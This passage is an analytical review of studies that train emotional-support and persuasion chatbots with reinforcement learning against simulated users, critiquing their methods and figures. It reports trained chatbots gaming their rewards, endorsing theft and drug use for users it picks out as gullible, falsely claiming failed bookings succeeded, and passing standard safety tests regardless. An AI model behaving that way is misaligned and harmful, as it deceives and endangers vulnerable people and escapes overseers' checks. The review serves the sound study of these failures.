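| GDP-Zero | 1.20 | 0.61 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 0.58 | 1.87 |
| DPDP | 1.32 | 1.04 | 1.38 | 1.65 | 0.55 | 1.89 |

PPDPP and TRIP, the planners that rely on reinforcement learning alone to improve their choices, were more biased and less varied than plain prompting with all three models. The loss of variety depended heavily on the model. With LLaMA3-70B, entropy was 1.85 for plain prompting and 0.74 for PPDPP. In base 2, that is like going from between three and four equally used strategies to fewer than two. With GPT-4.1, entropy barely changed, from 1.32 to 1.28, though Huang and colleagues mark the difference as statistically significant.

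The planners that search, GDP-Zero and DPDP, complicate the claim that all four planners are biased. In emotional support, both had lower bias scores and lower entropy than plain prompting with every model, and GDP-Zero's entropy of 0.61 with GPT-4.1 is the lowest in the table. These results are compatible because a planner can use only a few strategies and still tend to use them when they fit. Huang and colleagues suggest that search keeps strategies more balanced because it considers more options at each turn. That explanation fits the bias scores for emotional support but not GDP-Zero's entropy with GPT-4.1.

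By contrast, reasoning first made the choices of ProCoT with Qwen-32B more varied than plain prompting did, but its bias score more than doubled, from 0.73 to 1.68. More varied strategies may therefore still not suit the person.

The choice of language model affected the bias score as much as the choice of planner did. PPDPP with Qwen-32B had a bias score of 0.80, well below plain prompting with GPT-4.1 or LLaMA3-70B. If these scores are reliable, a developer worried about bias might gain more from changing the language model than from removing the planner.

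The evidence that reinforcement learning caused the narrowing is also incomplete. The fairest test would compare PPDPP with the same planner after imitation alone. Huang and colleagues instead compare it with a prompted language model, which differs from PPDPP in more than its training. Imitation seems an unlikely cause, since the human supporters used a wide range of strategies, but the results in the table don't rule it out.

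Reinforcement learning could narrow a planner's choices even if the simulated patient had only a mild preference. Suppose the patient reports relief in six out of ten conversations when the planner offers reassurance, and in four out of ten when it asks a question. Because nothing in the reward favours variety, the planner earns the most by offering reassurance every time, rather than 60% of the time, and training pushes it towards that.

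Huang and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they say that this kind of training "inevitably" concentrates a planner's strategies unless something encourages diversity. If questions worked best early in a conversation and suggestions worked best later, the planner with the highest reward would use both. Training should produce a very narrow planner only if the same strategy gets the most reward in nearly every situation, which is more likely with a patient who reacts favourably to it whatever the problem is.

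With GPT-4.1, the effect was larger in the task of persuading people to give to charity than in emotional support. PPDPP's entropy in the charity task was 0.26, compared with 2.08 for plain prompting, and its bias score was almost three times as high.

### Swapping the models

To find where the preferences come from, Huang and colleagues assigned each of three language models to the roles of supporter, help-seeker and critic in every combination. They ran all 27 combinations with four planners on three tasks, for a total of 324 experiments. They then changed the model in one role at a time and compared how often each strategy appeared.

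They measured similarity with a convergence score, which is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence can be calculated from entropy. If $P$ and $Q$ are the shares of each strategy in two experiments, the score is:

$$C = 1 - \left[H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}\right]$$

Identical shares score 1, and shares with no strategy in common score 0. The emotional support results differed greatly across the three roles.

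| Model that changed | Convergence score |
|---|---|
| Help-seeker | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Supporter | 0.5 to 0.7 (typical range across tasks) |
| Critic | about 0.8 |

A convergence score below 0.3 means a large change in the planner's choices. For example, a planner would score 0.29 if it offered reassurance on 95% of turns and asked questions on the other 5% with one help-seeker, then did the reverse with another. The planners in the experiment changed about that much or more when a different language model played the help-seeker.

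The critic's score of about 0.8 is harder to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' explanation. They argue that the choice of critic has a significant effect in emotional support, because progress there is subjective, and that critics agree more in the persuasion task. But they give a score of 0.4 for persuasion and 0.8 for emotional support. On their own scale, this means the critic mattered much more in persuasion, so either the two scores or the explanation is the wrong way round.

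The error may not matter much for the main result, because changing the help-seeker would still have had the larger effect if the true figure for the critic in emotional support were 0.4. The critic can also still have influence at a score of 0.8. A planner that went from 76% reassurance and 24% questions to 24% reassurance and 76% questions would score about 0.8, and most people would call that a substantial change.

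It makes sense that the help-seeker has more influence than the critic, because it writes the messages the critic judges and so determines how ambiguous they are. If the last message is "Thank you, I feel much better", most language models will probably agree that the person feels better. They could more easily disagree about an ambiguous message.

Random variation between training runs is another possible explanation, because Huang and colleagues don't report how similar two runs with the same three models would be. But runs with different critics presumably include the same random variation, and they still had a convergence score of about 0.8. If that figure is right, chance alone is unlikely to have lowered the score to 0.1 or 0.3.

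A more serious problem is that a change of strategy isn't always a bias. One language model might play someone who explains everything in the first message, and another someone who answers in three words. A good supporter would ask the quieter person more questions. The convergence score would count this sensible adjustment the same as a learned habit, so it can't show how much of the change is bias. Huang and colleagues conclude that the simulated help-seeker is the main source of bias, but they measured its influence on the choice of strategy, whether or not that influence was a bias.

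To separate the two, researchers could train several copies of PPDPP with different help-seekers, then give them all the same human transcripts and have each choose the next strategy. Any difference in their choices would then come from what the planners had learned, not from differences in the conversations. If the copies largely agreed, the planner would mostly be adapting to the person it was talking to, and the role-swapping result would be much less worrying.

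### Adding personas

If a planner learns only one set of preferences from one simulated help-seeker, an obvious remedy is to train it with many, as TRIP already does. Huang and colleagues gave the simulated help-seekers in all four planners different personas, based on the Big Five personality traits and decision-making styles. A language model wrote the persona descriptions. The table gives the bias scores in emotional support, first without personas and then with them.

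| Planner | GPT-4.1 | LLaMA3-70B | Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPDPP | 1.61 → 1.66 | 1.95 → 2.03 | 0.80 → 1.47 |
| TRIP | 1.57 → 1.80 | 2.00 → 2.16 | 1.14 → 1.28 |
| GDP-Zero | 1.20 → 2.17 | 1.42 → 1.62 | 0.58 → 0.92 |
| DPDP | 1.32 → 1.76 | 1.38 → 1.48 | 0.55 → 0.73 |

The bias rose in all 36 comparisons across emotional support, haggling and persuasion. However, according to the original table's caption, there was no statistically significant difference between planners with and without personas.

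Scores rose in all 36 comparisons, which would be very unlikely if personas had no effect and the comparisons were independent. But the comparisons share language models and persona descriptions, so they aren't independent, and Huang and colleagues don't specify which test they used. The results don't support the idea that personas reduce bias, and whether personas increase it is less certain than the paper's discussion suggests.

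The discussion also attributes the largest increase to the wrong planner. It credits PPDPP with GPT-4.1 with a rise of 0.97 in emotional support, but in the table PPDPP's score rose by only 0.05, while GDP-Zero's rose by 0.97.

The labelling error matters because it undermines Huang and colleagues' explanation for the rise. They suggest that personas make the simulated person more predictable, which lets reinforcement learning find and exploit the patterns, but GDP-Zero doesn't use reinforcement learning. It might instead exploit predictable reactions during its search. They test neither explanation.

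The table also shows that the main comparison of planners uses TRIP's bias scores with personas but the other three planners' scores without them. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since TRIP normally trains with varied users, but it makes TRIP look somewhat more biased relative to the others. Even without personas, TRIP's bias scores are higher than those for plain prompting with all three models.

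More varied patients didn't help, possibly because personas changed how easily patients reported relief but left them all preferring the same kind of support. Huang and colleagues suspect that personas encourage stereotyped reactions, which seems plausible because prompted models were poor at following instructions about resistance in the Reddit study.

The personas may also differ in the wrong ways. An introverted person who makes decisions slowly could still explain the problem in full and accept reassurance at once. The counsellors' difficult clients differed in their behaviour during the conversation, such as hiding the main problem or turning down advice. A planner that reassures everyone would get less reward with people who reject early reassurance, so adding such people to the training set might affect the planner more than varying personality would.

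### Narrow choices and harmful choices

None of these results shows that a planner prefers harmful strategies. In the tests of bias and variety, planners chose among ordinary strategies, such as questions, reassurance and suggestions. A planner that asked a question on every turn would have an entropy of 0 and be tiresome to talk to, but it might be less harmful than a planner with an entropy of 3 that divided its turns equally among eight strategies, half of which belittled the person.

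The bias score comes closer to measuring harm because it takes context into account. A planner that often reassures people prematurely, when it should ask a question, could leave them feeling unheard. But Huang and colleagues report only one bias score for each combination of planner and model, without showing which strategies the planner favoured. PPDPP's score of 1.95 with LLaMA3-70B could reflect too much reassurance, too much advice or too many questions, and these would affect a distressed person quite differently.

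A narrow range of strategies isn't always a fault. Someone who has just lost a parent may want a supporter who mostly listens, and a planner that kept switching strategies for the sake of variety could be worse. The planner should change its approach when the person needs something else, and entropy doesn't measure whether it does.

A planner can choose minimisation or confrontation only if someone includes it in the planner's list of strategies, as Huang and colleagues did in a separate experiment.

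## What planners chose when harmful strategies were available

In their third experiment, Huang and colleagues added four harmful strategies to the emotional support list: minimisation, interruption, confrontation and directing. They then tracked planners' choices over ten epochs (passes through the training data). Planners used the added strategies more as training went on, and those that used directing and minimisation tended to have higher success rates than those that kept to ordinary support.

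### The added strategies

The experiment also covered haggling and charity persuasion, each with its own additions.

| Task | Added strategies |
|---|---|
| Emotional support | Minimisation, interruption, confrontation, directing |
| Charity persuasion | Over-solicitation, coercion, shaming, deception |
| Haggling | Threat-making, aggressive demands, subjective criticism |

The paper mentions four added strategies for haggling but names only three. It takes its strategies from research on helping, persuasion, negotiation and charitable giving, including the 1999 edition of Hill's textbook, but doesn't define them. Most of the names are clear, but it's harder to tell what "interruption" means in a text chat where the two sides take turns. It may mean changing the subject before the person has finished explaining.

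GPT-4.1 simulated the conversations. Huang and colleagues say they tracked two planning algorithms but don't name them. GDP-Zero has no training epochs, so the two are probably among PPDPP, TRIP and DPDP.

### What changed over ten epochs

Use of harmful strategies rose with both algorithms. Huang and colleagues plot the rates in a graph but state no values in the text, so the exact size of the increase is unclear.

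If all eight ESConv strategies stayed on the list, the four added harmful strategies made up a third of the options, so a planner choosing at random would use them on a third of its turns. A planner that ended training at 10% would be using them less often than chance, and one that ended at 60% would be using them much more often. A planner that first imitates ESConv's supporters would start close to zero, because none of their messages carry the added labels, so almost any experimenting would look like a rise.

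The text singles out directing and minimisation for emotional support. It gives no specifics on how often planners chose interruption or confrontation, or whether either raised the success rate.

Huang and colleagues see the result as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. They didn't measure coping, but they plausibly suggest that quick solutions and directive advice may bring immediate relief without building a person's ability to cope.

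The link with success is also weaker evidence than it seems, because success rates usually rise during training anyway, as PPDPP's did without any harmful strategies to choose from. Two things that both rise over ten epochs will be correlated even if neither affects the other. A comparison with planners that had the same training but only the ordinary strategies would settle this. Huang and colleagues mention planners that used only appropriate strategies, but don't give their success rates in the text or explain how those planners were trained.

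Still, a steady rise with two different algorithms would be surprising if minimisation and directing regularly failed with the simulated help-seeker. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that the reward did not discourage these strategies, but weaker evidence that they worked better than ordinary support.

### Shaming in the charity task

Huang and colleagues offered shaming as a strategy only to planners that were persuading people to give to charity. They report that shaming and over-solicitation (asking too often or too insistently) were effective at getting people to promise donations, but they suspect these tactics would make donors lose trust in the charity.

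This result doesn't carry over to emotional support, because the two tasks define success differently. A donor who gives money to escape feeling ashamed counts as a success, but a help-seeker who feels ashamed would have to report feeling better before the critic counted the conversation as successful. A very compliant simulated help-seeker might still report feeling better after being shamed, but no published experiment seems to have given an emotional support planner the option of shaming.

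There is evidence that chatbots can shame people in distress for other reasons. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a companion chatbot with a therapist persona talking to a simulated middle-aged man who had suicidal thoughts. The chatbot mocked his drinking, brought up his wife's disappointment and laughed at how he described himself. The test used an existing companion chatbot rather than a planner trained to reduce reported distress, so it doesn't show whether such training encourages shaming.

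A test of whether a planner shames people would need a way to grade its replies. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a safety evaluation for AI counsellors, has a scale for the related behaviour of blaming. The lower levels cover mild, indirect harm and replies that dismiss a client's explanation and imply that the client is responsible. At the higher levels, the counsellor blames the client directly and imposes a change of behaviour.

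### Why a simulated help-seeker might reward minimisation

In PPDPP's simulation, Deng and colleagues instruct the language model to play a patient looking for help from the therapist. That role could lead the model to treat whatever the therapist offers as help. The one-sentence limit on its replies also leaves little room to accept part of what the therapist says and object to the rest.

A minimising reply presents the patient's problem as smaller than it seemed. If the model's output follows this interpretation, the natural next line is that the patient feels calmer. The critic then scores this explicit statement of relief as improvement.

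In an invented example, a patient writes that her sister has stopped answering her calls since an argument, and that she fears she has lost her. The planner chooses minimisation, and the therapist replies, "Sisters fall out all the time. In a week this will seem like nothing." The patient answers, "I suppose I'm making too much of it. I feel a bit calmer now." Suppose seven of the critic's ten answers are "better" and three are "solved". The average score of 0.65 exceeds PPDPP's threshold of 0.5, so the conversation ends at the first turn with a return of 0.65.

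Suppose the planner instead opens with a question about the argument. The patient admits that she accused her sister of never being there when their mother was ill. She feels no better afterwards, and the planner loses 0.1. Next, the therapist reflects her guilt back to her. She recognises it but is still upset, so the planner loses another 0.1. At the third turn, they work out a message she could send, and she says this helps. The critic's answers split evenly between "better" and "solved", for an average of 0.75. After the two penalties, the return is 0.55.

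The critic rates the longer conversation higher, but that conversation earns a lower return. To match the minimising reply's return, it would need an average rating of 0.85, or seven "solved" answers out of ten.

Minimisation doesn't have to work every time to be worth trying. Under PPDPP's rule, a reply that the patient rejects loses only the usual 0.1, however hurt she is. Suppose that after a rejection the planner can still have the longer conversation, which now returns 0.45 because it starts a turn late. If $p$ is the probability that the patient accepts the minimising reply, opening with it has the higher expected return when:

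$$0.65\,p + 0.45\,(1-p) > 0.55$$

This is true whenever $p$ is above one half. The sum assumes that a rejected reply does no lasting damage to the conversation, which is more plausible for a simulated patient than for a real one. It also uses PPDPP's original scores, because Huang and colleagues don't report their own reward values.

### Evidence that simulated clients comply

The explanation depends on simulated help-seekers being easy to win over. Heyan Huang and Yizhe Yang, who led the planner study, had already worked on this problem. Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of simulating clients in *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling*. They note that PPDPP's emotional support task uses the simplest of these, which tells the language model only what the client's problem is.

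The conversations are modelled on motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit such as drinking or smoking. The table compares the simplest simulated clients with the clients in 86 recorded sessions.

| Measure | Simplest simulated clients | Clients in recorded sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Receptiveness to the counsellor, from 1 to 5 | 4.42 | 3.27 |
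| Share motivated to change within 20 turns | 100% | 48% |
| Average turns before becoming motivated | 6.6 | 27.6 |

The recorded sessions come from demonstration videos made by experts, so they may not represent ordinary counselling. Clients in teaching videos may be unusually cooperative, but the simulated clients still gave in about four times as fast as they did.

In a small test with four client profiles, the researchers gave another simulator more detailed instructions: a full profile, a list of possible client behaviours and the lowest level of receptiveness. Experts still rated its clients as highly receptive.

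These simulated clients talked to a counsellor instructed to be empathetic, so they don't show how a simulated client reacts to poor support. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It compares a deliberately bad counsellor for people who smoke, instructed to persuade and confront, with two counsellors that followed motivational interviewing. GPT-5.2 played all the counsellors and clients, using 83 profiles drawn from sessions with real smokers. A conversation reached its goal when the client committed to change after discussing possible next steps.

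| Counsellor | Goal reached, ordinary simulated clients | Goal reached, stricter simulated clients | Quality with ordinary clients, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | 89% | 0% | 2.19 |
| General motivational interviewing | 94% | 23% | 4.70 |
| Specialised in drawing out motivation | 100% | 99% | 4.44 |

With ordinary simulated clients, the confrontational counsellor did almost as well as the general one at getting them to commit, and took slightly fewer turns (an average of 26.5 against 28.5). A reward based on whether the client agreed would hardly have distinguished the two, but a language model rating the quality of the same conversations scored the confrontational counsellor more than two points lower.

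The complete failure with stricter clients is less informative because it follows partly from the program's rules, which make these clients refuse or argue against changing when the counsellor confronts or pressures them. The specialised counsellor also had an advantage because it received some of the signals about the state of the conversation that controlled the client. None of these counsellors was a planner in training. The 89% result is more useful because it shows that a simulated client can reward confrontation almost as often as good counselling.

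Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clients Stop Following*, describe a similar pattern in simulated therapy. Many simulated clients resist at first but become compliant within a few turns, which creates "an illusion of therapeutic progress". This may be partly due to how language models are trained. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that, in two widely used datasets of preferred and rejected model responses, the preferred ones were more positive on average. Training on such preferences could make a model cheerful even when its role is to be distressed, though the analysis doesn't test this directly.

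Accepting a minimising reply isn't always a mistake, either. Someone who overestimates a danger may rightly feel better on learning that it is smaller. In the invented example, the sister may really call in a week. But the critic has only the conversation, which doesn't show whether the therapist was right.

### How far the experiment goes

The experiment's clearest limit is that Huang and colleagues supplied the harmful strategies themselves. Few developers would knowingly put minimisation on a planner's list of strategies, so the experiment is better evidence about the reward than about planners that people might use today. By contrast, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models directly on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive users in their replies.

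The simulated help-seekers may also have been reacting to something other than the planner's strategy, because the replies didn't always follow it. In a preliminary check on 100 samples from the emotional support dataset, the replies followed the instructed strategy 81.27% of the time. One pass-or-fail judgement per sample couldn't produce that figure, so the check must have counted something else, perhaps individual turns or repeated ratings.

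Whatever unit the check used, nearly a fifth of the replies didn't carry out the labelled strategy. Some successes credited to minimisation may have come from replies that the language model had softened into ordinary comfort. The average could also hide large differences between strategies. If the check covered the four added strategies equally, one could have failed three-quarters of the time and the other three never, and the overall figure would still be about 81%.

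The labels are not always a good guide to harm. "Directing" is close to the ordinary strategy of providing suggestions, and the difference can come down to wording. A planner that moved from suggesting a walk to telling someone to take one would show a rise in directing, though the conversation might change little. Confrontation isn't always considered harmful either. Qin and colleagues include it, along with reassurance, among the strategies their counselling system uses with resistant clients.

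The experiment on harmful strategies also used only one simulation model, GPT-4.1. Changing the simulated help-seeker greatly altered planners' choices in the role-swapping experiment, so the same planners might use minimisation far more or far less with another model.

The only full conversation in the paper is a price negotiation, not emotional support. A buyer haggles with a simulated seller over a sofa and loveseat, using a mixture of harmful and ordinary strategies. Huang and colleagues present it as an example of psychological pressure forcing the price down, from the seller's first offer of $550 to $420. This is how the price fell after each of the buyer's later messages.

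| Buyer's strategy | Added as harmful? | Seller's next price | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective criticism | Yes | $520 | $30 |
| Threat-making | Yes | $500 | $20 |
| Giving information | No | $480 | $20 |
| Aggressive demands | Yes | $450 | $30 |
| Countering without a new price | No | $430 | $20 |
| Threat-making | Yes | $420 | $10 |

The seller lowered the price by an average of $22.50 after harmful messages and $20 after ordinary ones, giving way whatever the buyer did. The first "threat" was also rather mild, since the buyer only pointed out that unsold furniture might cost money to move. The transcript supports the idea that simulated people are compliant, but it doesn't show that the harmful strategies lowered the price. A similar transcript from emotional support would have been more useful, because readers could have judged whether the replies labelled as minimisation belittled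 the person.

Finally, the help-seekers were simulated. Huang and colleagues frame the experiment as a question about "real-world dialogue quality" and predict from these simulated conversations that deploying such systems without safeguards could lead to widespread manipulation and a loss of trust in AI. Real people might argue, go quiet or leave after a minimising reply, and the chatbot might also behave differently with them. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared human and simulated users and found that language models' replies were more sycophantic and more opinionated when the user was simulated.

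### Minimising without the label

Taking minimisation off the list doesn't prevent minimising replies. A planner limited to ESConv's eight strategies can choose "affirmation and reassurance", and the language model can then write that sisters fall out all the time and this will soon seem like nothing. The patient and the critic would see the same words as in the invented example, so the return could still be 0.65. But a count of the planner's strategies would include this reply as ordinary reassurance.

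Language models may be especially prone to this. According to *SweetieChat* (2024), they favour reassurance and suggestions over other kinds of support and tend to rush to solutions before they understand the person's situation.

Well-meant comfort can also minimise a person's distress. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024) includes a language model's comments on a supporter's messages to a teenager under pressure from their parents. The supporter had written, "I am sure they just want what is best", and added that they had been through the same thing as a teen. The model flagged this as possibly invalidating because it used the parents' good intentions to excuse the pressure. It also flagged "make sure you do it", meant as encouragement, for telling the teenager what to do. These comments came from a model, not the teenager, but they concern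 wording, which a list of strategies doesn't control.

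## What happens when whole chatbots are trained on simulated feelings

Training a planner leaves the language model that writes the replies unchanged. Some researchers train that language model itself, so the reward can change the wording of replies and what the chatbot learns isn't limited to a list of strategies. In one study, chatbots trained this way learned to encourage drug use and theft. In another, a chatbot became much better at pleasing a simulated user, apparently through empathy. A third study reports that optimisation improved counselling.

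### Approval as the reward

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. In their therapy setting, a user writes a message about a harmful habit or urge, such as gambling, smoking, theft or violence. The chatbot also receives notes on the user's history and character. It sends one reply, which ends the conversation.

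Another language model then predicts how the user would rate the reply from 1 to 10. The program averages the possible ratings, weighted by their probability, so a reply that is equally likely to get an 8 or a 9 scores 8.5. The top sixteenth of conversations count as a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs down. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give replies like those in the top group and less likely to give replies like those in the bottom group. The cycle then repeats with the updated chatbot.

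The rating reflects how much the user likes the reply, which isn't the same as feeling less distressed. What the user likes depends on the prompt. In the overspending scenarios, some simulated users want the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, and others want it to discourage them. Williams and colleagues call the first group "gameable" because a chatbot can get good ratings from them by doing harm.

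When every user was gameable, the chatbot began to encourage harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. It was built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training had made almost all of its therapy replies unproblematic. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, wanted to hear that she could take medication from work and sell it. The trained chatbot called the plan clever, described the theft as a loan and told her how to avoid notice. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

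The chatbot learned to approve, which isn't surprising because the prompt told these users to want approval. But it found harmful replies by trying out variations on its own replies, without being given any to copy. It also wasn't given harmful strategies to choose from, unlike the planner in the experiment with added strategies. The reward was strong enough to override the chatbot's safety training.

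### Targeting susceptible users

Many people who tell a therapy chatbot about an addiction would presumably dislike being encouraged to continue. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed these users with "gameable" ones, who respond well to such encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harm in that group while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. It could identify gameable users from notes that described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

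One published comparison involves a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days and is tempted to take some to get through the week. A chatbot trained with 10% gameable users told him to take it when the notes said he treated the therapist's words as absolute truth. When the notes instead said he was willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, it suggested exercise or meditation.

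The chatbot didn't need such obvious clues. In a follow-up experiment, half the users were gameable, and the only sign was that they preferred red to blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from the original descriptions, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it behave more cautiously. In another version, the two groups had identical notes and first messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others, who wanted to hear "don't do it".

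Ordinary safety tests could easily miss this. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). An average satisfaction score would be no better, because the users who received the harmful replies liked them.

### Vetoing bad examples

Williams and colleagues then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried several versions, including one with a long list of principles and one with a five-point scale of harm. Vetoing often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best.

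In the therapy setting, the veto removed much of the openly harmful material, but the chatbot could still learn harmful replies from the remaining borderline examples. For instance, a reply that sympathises with a gambler and leaves out the risks might pass the veto and still teach the chatbot that users like to hear less about risks.

Vetoing also had a side effect when the chatbot's task was to book tickets and the booking system failed. Without a veto, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, but with one it learned to talk the user out of booking, which is harder to recognise as deception. Williams and colleagues don't report a similar shift in the therapy setting, so this is only indirect evidence that a veto could lead to subtler manipulation of people in distress.

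Adding general safety examples to the training data didn't reduce the chatbot's harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which could give developers false confidence.

The experiment has no real users, but Williams and colleagues argue that its results matter as long as a small minority of real people would reward harmful replies. This is plausible, though the size of that minority is unknown. Each therapy conversation is also a single exchange, so the experiment can't test whether a chatbot would steer someone gradually or end a conversation early. The researchers tried training on conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm than the short conversations did.

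### Rewarding the final emotion score

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used longer conversations and a reward closer to the one in planner training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, on 500 scenarios in which a simulated user talks about a problem. Each user has a personality, a detailed background and a hidden intention, such as wanting advice or someone to listen.

After each reply, the language model playing the user analyses how well the reply fits the user's intention and changes an emotion score by between −10 and 10 points. The score runs from 0 to 100. If $e_T$ is the score at the end of the conversation, the reward is:

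$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

A user whose score reaches 100 can thank the chatbot and say goodbye, and one whose score falls very low leaves the conversation. Otherwise, it continues to the turn limit, which the paper gives as ten in one place and eight in another.

These rules put less pressure on the chatbot to finish quickly than PPDPP's do. A user who starts at 50 needs at least five replies to reach 100, so a single comforting message can't end the conversation in success. The rules also don't penalize extra turns. If a painful first question lowers the score by 8 points, six very good replies can still raise it to 100, and the chatbot gets the same reward as if it had skipped the question and reached 100 in five. But a painful question is riskier with someone near the bottom of the scale, because that person may leave before it can help.

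This reasoning assumes that only the final score counts, which is how Wang and colleagues describe their experiments. Elsewhere they say that intermediate training steps use the current score. If so, a painful question would also lower the reward for its own turn.

They trained four versions of the chatbot, using two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. With each algorithm, one version wrote out its thoughts before replying and the other replied directly. The table gives the results on 100 new scenarios.

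| Version | Average final score | Reached 100 | Ended below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% |
| PPO, direct reply | 61.7 | 24% | 23% |
| PPO, thinking first | 79.2 | 42% | 9% |
| GRPO, direct reply | 68.3 | 26% | 10% |
| GRPO, thinking first | 72.0 | 34% | 10% |

The best version scored close to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, which scored 82.4. About half of the best version's conversations ended with a score between 10 and 100, so they presumably ran until the turn limit. Before training, most users became so unhappy with the chatbot that their conversations ended below 10.

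The chatbot also used more praise and what Wang and colleagues call "deep empathy", while advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare. In the best version, the figure for deep empathy rose from 0.8 to 6.53. The paper describes these figures as proportions of turns, but they may be percentages or counts per conversation. Early in training, advice lowered the user's score by about 4 points on average, but by the end it raised the score.

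This is evidence against the idea that rewarding better feelings always teaches a chatbot to tell people what to do. But the simulated users were instructed to seek a heart-to-heart talk, and their hidden intention was to get advice in only 58 of the 500 training scenarios. Listening and praise should therefore earn more reward than telling users what to do.

### Does the emotion score resist reward hacking?

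Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. Wang and colleagues argue that their score resists reward hacking because it follows from explicit reasoning about a particular user, whereas many reward models give a number without an explanation. They add that the users want different things, so no single trick should please them all, and that the chatbot didn't earn its higher scores simply by writing longer replies.

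The explanations are useful because researchers can read them and look for mistakes. But the paper calls the score "verifiable", which suggests more certainty than the score offers. A program can check a mathematical answer against the correct one, but here a language model decides how an imaginary person feels, and there is no correct answer to check against. If the model consistently overrates flattery, explaining each score won't remove that bias, and the chatbot might learn the bias more easily because it is consistent.

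The simulator's instructions define the score as how much the character enjoys the conversation and is engaged in it, so it also doesn't measure distress directly. Someone could enjoy talking to a flattering chatbot and still be just as worried about losing their job.

The variety of users is a better defence. In about a quarter of the training scenarios, the user wants to hear that they are not at fault (66 scenarios) or wants praise for what they did (57). But in 66 others the user wants help to reflect on their own part in what happened, and in another 66 they want a critical analysis of the underlying problems. A chatbot that agreed with everyone should do badly with these users.

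It is less clear whether it would, because the standard simulator is fairly lenient. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may respond well to general encouragement even when the reply doesn't address the user's goal. They also found that chatbots trained to reply directly tended to settle on generic lines such as "You're not alone". Yet the PPO version that replied directly scored 61.7, almost the same as OpenAI's o3 at 62.7. Generic comfort may therefore earn a good deal of reward, but it probably doesn't fully explain the score, since a language model judge rated that version's suggestions highly.

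A stricter simulator, which hides its intentions and gives a better score only when the chatbot addresses them, offers a partial test. The best chatbot trained with the lenient simulator scored 79.2 with that simulator and 59.6 with the strict one. Some of what it learned seems to carry over, and part of the drop is expected because the strict test is harder. Chatbots trained with the strict simulator did worse on both tests, perhaps because they rarely received enough reward to learn what worked. Making a simulator stricter is therefore not a simple solution to reward hacking.

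All these scores come from DeepSeek-V3, which played the user in both training and testing. The test scenarios were new, but a habit that exploited the way DeepSeek simulates a satisfied person would work equally well in them. DeepSeek also labelled the chatbot's strategies, using categories that would hide some of the behaviour in question. "Deep empathy" includes agreeing with the user's view, and there is no category for asking questions, minimising or offering premature reassurance. The change in strategies could therefore reflect better listening, more agreement or both.

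### Learning from real help-seekers' ratings

*Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* may be a counterexample because its training for counselling starts from real help-seekers' ratings of their own feelings in ESConv.

A language model reads a complete conversation and rewrites supporter messages that could have been better. A second model continues the conversation from the rewritten message. A third model predicts the reward for the new ending, using real conversations and their rewards as examples. The chatbot then learns from both the original and rewritten conversations, without talking to a simulated user during training.

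The researchers trained the second model on human conversations because ordinary language models wrote "overly agreeable" responses. They also trained a version on the quarter of conversations with the lowest rewards, to imitate people who are harder to help. This is a sensible way to avoid a help-seeker who accepts anything, but it may not go far enough for counselling. Because of ESConv's selection criteria, even the people in it who were hardest to help had probably improved somewhat.

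According to the paper, the method produced much more effective chatbots for counselling and charity persuasion than prompting or training on the original conversations did. The results in its main text are for persuasion, where 15 people talked to the chatbots and could donate up to $2. The table compares their average donations with those of simulated donors.

| Chatbot | Real people | Simulated donors |
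|---|---|---|
| ProCoT | $0.51 | $0.40 |
| GDP-Zero | $0.42 | $0.35 |
| Imitates the best human conversations | $0.31 | $0.42 |
| Reinforcement learning on invented conversations | $0.52 | $0.64 |
| Imitates the best conversations after rewriting | $0.35 | $0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning on rewritten conversations | $0.57 | $0.85 |

The new method beat the next best chatbot by 21 cents with simulated donors but by only 5 cents with real people. If each person talked to each chatbot three times, there were 45 conversations per chatbot, and the uncertainty in the new method's average would be about 11 cents, so the lead among real people could easily be due to chance. The researchers attribute the larger lead in simulation to the fact that half of the simulated donors were unfriendly or sceptical, because they think the method is especially good with such people.

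People also rated the new chatbot's replies 3.8 out of 5 for naturalness, the highest of the six, and 3.7 for relevance, just below the best score of 3.8. So optimisation didn't make the conversations noticeably worse. This is mildly encouraging, but we can't tell from charity persuasion results whether the method improves emotional support.

### Harmful validation and minimisation

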